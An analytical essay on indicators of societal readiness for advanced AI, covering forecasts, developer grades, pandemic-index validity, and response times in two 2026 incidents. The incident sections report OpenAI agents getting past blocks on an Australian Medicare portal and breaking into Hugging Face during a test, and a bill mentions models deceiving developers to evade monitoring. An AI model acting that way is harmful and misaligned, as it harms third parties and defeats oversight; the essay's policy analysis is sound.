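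Workshop participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030, but at least some of the questions also leave out this premise. For instance, forecasters predict whether a public incident list will exist on 1 January 2030, whatever AI can do by then. If AGI were about to arrive, alarm beforehand might have made such a list much more likely, so a low score is not quite a forecast that society will be unready for AGI. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* shows the current value, weekly change and weights alongside the questions.

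### What has happened since the workshop

Forecasts for three of the questions show how the formula works on real expectations. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) covers one of the two questions tied for first. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) is a question where "yes" is the bad outcome. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other* is about joint safety research.

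| Question | Forecast of "yes" | Forecasters | Score on this question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public US list of AI safety incidents on 1 January 2030 | 58.5% (October 2025) | 37 | 17 |
| A frontier model released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 60% (October 2025) | 49 | −20 |
| The same question | 75% (June 2026) | 63 | −50 |
| Every frontier lab collaborating with another on safety on 1 January 2030 | 11% (June 2026) | 51 | −78 |

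The outlook for evaluation worsened between October and June, although part of the change may come from the 14 extra forecasters. With the eight questions weighted equally, the evaluation question alone would have lowered the index by nearly four points.

The wording of the questions explains much of the pessimism. The answer to the question about releases is "yes" if even one developer skips evaluation. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 65 per cent. Similarly, a single lab's refusal makes the answer to the collaboration question "no". Both answers therefore depend on the least careful developer, which is sensible if one dangerous model could do great harm, but improvement among the other developers would hardly affect them.

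The main legislative change is in California. Its law on advanced AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Large developers must disclose their safety protocols and comply with them, but they do not have to hire an independent auditor. The law therefore meets two of the three parts of the workshop's demand. At federal level, the forecast probability that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 rose from 25 per cent in October 2025 to 34 per cent in June 2026.

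A law can also satisfy the demand without changing much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding US state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. A company that must comply with a policy it wrote itself also has a reason to write a weak one. To prevent this, the US advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes federal minimum standards for the policies and independent checks that companies meet them.

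A government's incident list could be complete under its own rules and still omit the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year, depending on how those rules define an incident. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the Act's definition for AI systems would not cover the break-in, mainly because "property" seems to mean physical objects and nothing physical was damaged. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office in July 2026, would count loss of control without that condition, as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The break-in has a good chance of qualifying under that bill.

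Metaculus also announced an additional question, about a global treaty for distributing AI's benefits, but in July 2026 it still listed eight questions. Forecasters gave a similarly worded question, listed beside one by AABoyles (2020), a probability of 0.5 per cent in October 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) agree in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that no systematic arrangement exists. If eight equally weighted questions averaged zero, a ninth at 0.5 per cent would lower the index to −11. It would reflect a real weakness, but its forecast would barely change, so it would add almost no new information over time.

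### Warning signs in the technology

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a way to use progress in AI research as an early warning of a major change. Experts first choose the change they want warning of, such as AI that can do most human work. They then list the advances it would require and draw arrows from each advance to those it would help bring about. An advance with many outgoing arrows can serve as a warning, because progress on it would probably speed up progress on many others. Cremer and Whittlestone call these advances canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

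One of their examples is flexible memory, a system's ability to store information, retrieve it later and update it as it learns. It was a good choice, since Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that better memory can let a model use abilities it already has.

The method depends on the experts' diagram being right. An advance that they consider essential may turn out to be unnecessary if developers find another route, in which case the danger grows without any warning from the canary. Combining several experts' diagrams reduces this risk, unless the experts share the same theory of intelligence. A canary also helps only if somebody is watching for it and the people at risk have agreed how to respond. A ministry could, for example, commit its staff beforehand to testing the strongest available models against hospital systems within a month of a given advance.

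### Adapting to AI that already exists

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues point out that controlling what developers build and release becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They recommend combining these controls with adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion.

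"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts adaptive measures by where they interrupt the path from AI to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against AI-assisted fraud, a government might prosecute the sellers of scam software, banks might delay unusual transfers, and a compensation scheme might repay the victims. The paper applies the same three types to its own cases, including election manipulation and people losing control to AI decision-makers.

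Total harm is a poor indicator of how well a society is adapting to AI. Losses from fraud may rise even while a society adapts well, because the AI has improved faster than the defences. A bank could measure adaptation better by sending its staff the same AI-written scam messages this year and next, and counting how many people fall for them each time. The repeated messages would cover only the first year's scams, so the bank would also have to add new ones.

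The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the case for resilience, the ability to resist shocks, absorb them, recover and adapt. It argues that safeguards on models will sometimes fail, so society needs protection that does not depend on them. Examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. The report gives governments a good list of things to fund but no agreed score for a country's resilience.

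### Grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of AI, publishes letter grades for the companies that build it. A panel of independent experts bases the grades on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, the panel considered 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, the highest overall grade. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people.

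These low marks matter more than the overall grades for judging readiness for AGI, because a company can earn a respectable average from how it handles present-day systems. The institute has a cause to promote, and other experts might mark more generously. But the grades for individual areas let readers see what the panel objected to and let companies compare themselves with their rivals.

Much of the evidence such a panel can see from outside consists of written documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies with published policies that include commitments on accountability and on updating the policy. Most also describe levels of dangerous capability that would require stronger safeguards. These policies are good evidence that the companies accept such commitments in principle, but much weaker evidence that all 12 would delay a profitable model that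 reached one of those levels. OpenAI did, however, slow Astra's release after applying its own threshold.

### What one group of experts asked for

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts more about the resilience of people than about that of governments. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports answers from 386 technologists, academics, business people and policy specialists, who responded between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026.

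Of these experts, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 56 per cent thought it would by then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. About half said that people would be somewhat to very resilient, while 45 per cent said they would be only a little resilient or not at all. The experts were also divided over whether people would be satisfied with AI: 33 per cent expected them to be mostly satisfied, 31 per cent mostly dissatisfied, and 33 per cent equally both.

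The percentages do not represent expert opinion in general. The center invited more than 4,000 people it had chosen, and fewer than one in ten replied. People with strong fears or hopes also had more reason to write the essays it requested. The written answers are more valuable than the percentages because they contain ideas that other frameworks leave out. Respondents worried most about the loss of human agency. They described people deferring to AI about jobs, loans and medical care until they can no longer judge the options or contest the result.

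Many added that most people would accept this passively and so feel no need to be resilient. Satisfaction surveys would miss that problem. Researchers could instead check whether people still notice when an AI system gives them bad advice, and whether they know how to challenge a decision it made about them.

The respondents' proposals include independent safety audits before release, international treaties, standard watermarks for AI-generated content, and taxes that discourage companies from replacing people. They also want schools to teach what Anderson and Rainie call "existential literacy", which covers values and purpose as well as how AI works. An audit requirement is easy to check, but turning existential literacy into a criterion that can be checked would take a good deal of work.

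### Five kinds of readiness

The indicators from all these approaches fall into five groups.

| Kind of readiness | What society needs to do | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice new capabilities and harms | Canaries; incident lists; third-party evaluations |
| Authority to act | Require a change or stop a release | Laws on safety policies and audits; legal red lines |
| Technical capacity | Test AI systems and defend against them | Skilled evaluators; hardened infrastructure; tools that detect AI-generated content |
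| Protection of people | Keep individuals from harm and help those who suffer it | Ways to contest decisions; support for displaced workers; AI education |
| International channels | Warn other countries and agree limits with them | Treaties; shared safety bodies; arrangements for sharing benefits |

Each approach covers some of these categories well and others barely at all, so someone who consulted only one could overlook a whole category. The main questions in the AGI Readiness Index concern detection and authority, and the developer grades cover much the same topics inside companies. Bernardi and colleagues add technical defences and help for victims, while the Elon experts concentrate on protecting people.

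Forecasters' expectations also vary widely between groups of indicators. In October 2025, they gave a 10 per cent chance that the US government would have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. They thought a new international AI safety organisation was more likely. Their forecast that one with at least three members of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, would exist before 2029 rose from 40 per cent, in a list from Metaculus, to 49 per cent in June 2026. At that point they gave only a 5 per cent chance of a treaty between the United States and China to limit AGI before 2030, perhaps because states find it much easier to set up a forum for discussion than to accept binding limits.

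Independent checks have the broadest support. The workshop participants, ARI and the Elon experts all want them, and OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law includes third-party audits. These groups agree less about what should happen when a model fails. "Third-party auditing" could mean an auditor who can only publish a report or one who can block a release.

A deeper disagreement is over whether to restrict AI or prepare for it. Bernardi and colleagues want both. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, put resilience first and argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. Their case is strongest for threats such as fraud, where banks can learn from each attack. It is weaker for harms so large or sudden that there would be no chance to learn from them and try again. In those cases, a legal power to stop a release would be more useful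 than a good recovery plan.

People also disagree about how much should be fixed in advance. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues for institutions that can experiment and update their standards, and against unnecessary barriers for smaller developers. Some of the Elon experts want enforceable red lines. Flexible standards suit a technology that changes every few months, but a company under commercial pressure can use that flexibility to get them relaxed. One solution would be to fix which body decides and by when, but let it revise the tests.

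### Promises and abilities

Many of these indicators count commitments rather than the capacity to fulfil them. A government can pass an audit law when hardly anyone is qualified to carry out the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint, which it says lists obligations that must be met in sequence without stating their prerequisites. Severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, for example, depend on other things being in place first. If Congress enacted the whole list, the country would score much higher on an index of laws but would not immediately be better able to find a dangerous flaw.

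If somebody could satisfy an indicator by signing or publishing a document, the indicator counts a promise. There is usually a version that is harder to satisfy and measures an ability.

| Kind of readiness | Promise | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A public incident list exists | The share of known serious incidents that appear on it |
| Authority to act | A law requires audits | Officials have made a developer fix a fault before release |
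| Technical capacity | A testing institute has a budget | Its staff find faults that someone has planted in a model |
| Protection of people | Citizens may contest an AI decision | The share of wrong decisions that officials reverse |
| International channels | Two governments sign an agreement | One has warned the other about a real incident |

Promises are still useful indicators of readiness. They often precede action, because officials usually need a law before they can make a developer do anything. Forecasters also need questions that anyone can settle from the public record, and checking that a law exists is much easier than checking that it works.

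Careful wording can keep non-binding promises from counting as readiness. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a question about 2025, counted only legislation with binding requirements, such as mandatory standards or prohibited uses. It excluded executive orders and voluntary guidelines, so Trump's order of June 2026 and the White House accord of September would not count under the same rules. The rules also excluded new agency regulations under existing law, which can bind companies just as firmly, so they would miss some real progress.

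The ability indicators also have problems. If an agency has never intervened, it may be weak, or developers may be behaving well because they know it could intervene. Governments may keep their warnings to one another secret. The planted-fault test is the most practical of the five, because the people who plant the faults know the right answers. A testing institute could publish how many faults its staff found without revealing what they were, and forecasters could then predict how well the staff would do in future tests.

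## Testing readiness scores against real events

Only an emergency tests a whole country's readiness, whereas a testing institute can plant a fault at any time. After an emergency, researchers can compare scores published beforehand with how each country coped. This checks the scores' predictive validity, which is how well they predict the outcome they are meant to predict. No AI emergency has yet struck many countries at once, so nobody can test an AI readiness index this way. The best-documented test comes from public health.

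### The Global Health Security Index in 2020

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index came out in October 2019, at about the time Covid-19 began (Goldschmidt, *The Global Health Security Index*, 2022). Its compilers scored countries on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, and on health care, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability to biological threats. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second.

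By June 2020 both were among the worst-hit countries. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, a 2021 commentary, contrasts them with Jamaica and Fiji, which had virtually eliminated the virus although the index ranked them among the least prepared. Taiwan and Hong Kong, two of the best performers at that point, were not in the index.

A few striking cases prove little, so researchers calculated correlations across many countries. If preparedness saved lives, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 with the GHS Index and with the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a World Health Organization assessment of similar capacities. The correlations were positive, at 0.31 and 0.37 respectively. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths,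 though a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between countries.

The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but failed to predict deaths. The IMF and Oxford Insights indices also agree closely, and they too could fail to predict real events.

Higher scores were not associated with faster detection of a first case either. Countries at greater risk of importing the virus from China tended to find a case sooner, presumably because the virus reached them earlier. Another early study looked at the rich countries of the OECD and reached the conclusion in its title, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. Most of the published tests had similar results, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, and several found the same perverse link between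 scores and deaths.

### Correcting the death counts

Those early studies mostly relied on reported deaths, which depend on how completely a country records them. Suppose Covid-19 kills 1,000 people per million in one country, which records 95 per cent of the deaths, and 1,500 per million in another, which records 40 per cent. The first country reports 950 deaths per million and the second 600, so the first appears to have done much worse even though its true death rate was a third lower. Age also distorts the comparison, because Covid-19 was far deadlier for old people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations.

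*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems and held national income constant. In the table, a ratio below 1 means countries with higher GHS scores had lower death rates.

| Deaths in the first 300 days | Death-rate ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for unrecorded deaths | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
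| Corrected for unrecorded deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, a score 10 per cent higher on the index went with a death rate about 10 per cent lower. The result is borderline because the range around the ratio only just reaches 1.00, which would mean no difference. The link was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84, and strongest for the detection part of the JEE, with a ratio of 0.73.

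Jorge Ledesma and colleagues addressed the same problems in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023 by using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times), adjusted for age. By this measure, countries with higher GHS scores had lower mortality. But the result held with one research institute's estimates of excess deaths and not with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, so whether it is right depends on which estimates are most accurate.

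The date of the test also matters. In the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and deaths early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. The correlation reversed without any correction for age, because the virus had had time to reach everyone. Vaccination had also begun by then, and uptake varied widely across Europe, so some of the change may have little to do with what the index measured. The sample is also small, at no more than 28 countries.

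Researchers still disagree about how well preparedness scores predict outcomes. In *The Lancet* in 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and infection rates across 177 countries, even after standardising the data. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. In July 2026, Jang, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* that the differences in excess deaths between countries were incompletely explained. The most defensible reading is that the index had some predictive value, probably not much, and that the studies of summer 2020 were too early to detect it.

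### What this means for AI indices

Compilers of an AI readiness index should say in advance which outcome it is meant to predict and how to measure that outcome in the same way everywhere. Using a count of reported AI incidents would repeat the mistake of 2020, because countries with good monitoring will report more of them. The index should also predict the outcome better than GDP per person does. Otherwise, governments could use that one figure instead of 69 indicators.

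A country can have a capacity and still fail to use it effectively. The United States had excellent laboratories in February 2020, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out test kits with a faulty component, and widespread testing started weeks late. Such failures cannot be predicted by counting laboratories, but an index can also include drills in which staff have to use the resources they have.

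Leadership and trust are harder to score. Surveys can measure trust, but people may trust their doctors and not their ministers, and their answers can change within months. Leadership can change in a day, and a compiler who marked a government down for poor leadership would look partisan. Compilers can at least state that their scores omit both factors, and publish a wide margin of error instead of ranking countries to a decimal place.

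### The Medicare portal

There has been no AI disaster on the scale of a pandemic, so the best available evidence on AI readiness is how quickly people responded to individual incidents. Two incidents from 2026 have reliable dates.

On 18 June, US time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks on an Australian website for Medicare statistics and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The most detailed account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

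| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gains access |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and take the portal offline |
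| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |

OpenAI took 84 days to give notice by email after the access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. That figure counts from the US date of the access to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days. The difference is trivial here but would matter under a 24-hour deadline. OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

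Services Australia, like OpenAI, was slow to act. It took a day and a half to open the email and another four days to close the portal. The government could fairly reply that the inbox attracts hoaxes and that the harm was minor, although nobody could have known the harm was minor before reading the message. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw in about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, a daily check is too slow even when everything works.

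### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this publicly the next day.

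OpenAI detected the problem 14 days before the break-in if an alert counts as detection, or nine days after it if somebody has to understand what is happening. Its technical report describes the early alert, on 27 June, about odd activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a further alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to discover the break-in came on 19 July and concerned later activity inside the company.

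OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its monitoring tools worked, but it had no rule for what to do when a test behaved like an attack. It has since promised severity-based triggers for escalation and clearer authority to pause or terminate an activity.

Outside checks cover only part of this timeline. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the whole response from 19 July, and OpenAI is the main source for those events. Other accounts agree on most of the dates, though *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging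 Face on 16 July, while OpenAI puts it on 17 July.

### Comparing the response times

| Interval | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| From access until anyone recognised an intrusion | Up to 55 days (OpenAI) | Apparently under a day (Hugging Face) |
| From access until OpenAI knew its models were responsible | Up to 55 days | 9 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | At least 29 days | Same day |
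| From the victim's learning of it until access was closed | 4 days | 2 days |
| From access until the public knew | About 14 weeks | 5 days |

OpenAI looks much better in the right-hand column, but it had less choice in that case. Hugging Face had already gone public and called in the police, and the two companies were comparing stolen credentials when they realised they were investigating the same incident. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident, so it is the better test of the company's own procedures for telling a victim, although it is only one case.

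A legal reporting deadline would have shortened the delay in notifying Services Australia by less than a third. EU data protection law gives organisations 72 hours from discovery to report a breach. If the same rule had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, it would have had to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 58 days after the access instead of 84. Most of the delay came before discovery, which a reporting deadline cannot shorten. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a reason not to search thoroughly for breaches, which is an argument for testing detection separately.

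### Who had a duty to tell whom

OpenAI faced no such deadline in Australia. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to do so. The incident definitions in the EU's AI Act and California's law would probably not have required a report in the Hugging Face case either.

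Reports differ on how firmly Australia has committed to a reporting rule. In November, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said the country would make immediate reporting mandatory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation is only that officials consider such a rule, and that it sets no start date. Both reports can be true, since the government plans legislation for 2027 and immediate reporting will not be mandatory until it passes.

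Within the government, the weak point was communication with the AI Safety Institute. Services Australia told the ASD on the day it confirmed the flaw, but it had not contacted the institute when a minister's adviser asked about this on 19 September. The agency's security chief replied that he was happy to do so the following week. He had reasonably treated the breach as an ordinary cyber incident, and his procedures apparently made no distinction for incidents involving an AI agent.

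### Which indicators would have helped

A country index would not have revealed any of this. The IMF and Oxford Insights do not measure how often agencies check their email. Australia would have received credit on any index that counts having an AI safety institute, but its institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

An audit of basic security would have been a better indicator. The ASD publishes the Essential Eight, a list of basic security measures such as prompt software updates. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that in May 2026 the Department of Home Affairs told agencies to implement the list because AI was cutting the time that attacks take from days to hours. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the breached portal was an outdated system. An audit against the list would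 probably have marked it as a risk, though it might not have found the particular flaw.

For OpenAI, the closest existing indicator was the Future of Life Institute's grade for existential safety. The grade reflected the right kind of weakness, but no company had scored above a D, so no one could have inferred from it that OpenAI's on-call staff lacked a rule for stopping a test.

Hugging Face found a gap that no index covers. The safety guardrails of leading commercial models blocked its attempt to analyse the attack, so it had to switch to an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers. It now advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An auditor could check in an afternoon whether an organisation has done this.

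### Measures that can be checked

Three times would cover most of what went wrong in these cases, provided that everyone defines them in the same way:

- time to detect, from the first unauthorised access until a named person records it as an incident;
- time to notify, from that record until somebody at the affected organisation reads the message;
- time to contain, from that record until responders have closed off the access.

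Under this wording, an automatic alert that staff dismiss does not stop the first clock, and an unread email does not stop the second. Public incident lists could include these dates with little extra work. The AI Incident Database already lists the Hugging Face incident as number 1604, dated 11 July, but a single date cannot show how fast anyone responded.

Average detection times can make the worst performers look good. An organisation that suffers ten intrusions, spots two within an hour and never notices the other eight has an average detection time of under an hour. Publishing the slowest time as well as the average would not help, because missed intrusions have no detection time. The organisation has to stage some intrusions itself and report what share its staff caught.

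Fast reporting can also be the wrong goal, because a company that must notify agencies within hours will send more false alarms, and the agencies may start to ignore them. Regulators could allow a short first notice before the facts are confirmed, and track how many of these notices turn out to be mistaken.

### Results of exercises

Staged events have an advantage over real ones because the organisers know exactly when the trouble began. In December 2026, about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries spent seven days defending simulated versions of their own national systems in an exercise called Cyber Coalition. In *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), a member of Ireland's cyber command told The Irish Times that one of the country's two teams lost control of its virtual energy grid for 10 to 15 minutes, while the other never lost it. Readiness scores need this kind of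 measurement, but the different results from two teams in the same country also show the limits of a national score.

One of the lead planners of that exercise confirmed that the attackers did not use AI, according to Head Topics' *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026). Defenders who recover quickly from human hackers may not recover as quickly from hundreds of AI agents working around the clock.

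Government bodies have held some exercises on AI itself, mostly in the United States:

- On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day discussion of an adversary whose AI attacks its networks faster than people can respond. The head of Army Cyber Command came away with 19 points to work on, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.
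- In July members of two House committees played US officials in a closed war game about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent simulated the attacks on ports, railways and utilities, according to the committees' statement on EIN Presswire.

The think tank RAND has funded and run the exercises that come closest to simulating an AGI emergency. *Infinite Potential* reports on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, much as Hugging Face did in July. They also found that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

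These American exercises were discussions, so they can reveal that nobody knows who is in charge, but not how long a real team would take to shut down a server. They are more useful when organisers define success beforehand. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley reports one firm's advice to set measures such as response time and the correct escalation route. A security researcher he interviewed said that people without a clear plan end up treating the exercise as a role-playing game.

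A government could rehearse the Medicare case cheaply. An exercise team would send realistic reports of an AI intrusion to agencies' public inboxes, some of them late on a Friday. Each report would include a code that lets the agency's head confirm that it is a drill. The team would record when somebody read the report, when the ASD and the AI Safety Institute heard, and when the agency was ready to take the system offline. Services Australia's real times of 35 hours, five and a half days and nine days would be the baseline. A similar drill could test Hugging Face's response times. The July attack began on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

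Drill results would themselves need to be checked against real events, since staff who expect an exercise may do better than they would on an ordinary weekend. Researchers could also use drill results to test the country indices. With results from all 34 countries in Cyber Coalition, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.46 between readiness scores and recovery times. They would need about 80 countries to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.31, the figure from the early Covid studies. Every country would also have to face the same attack, but in 2026 each one tailored the scenario to its own systems.
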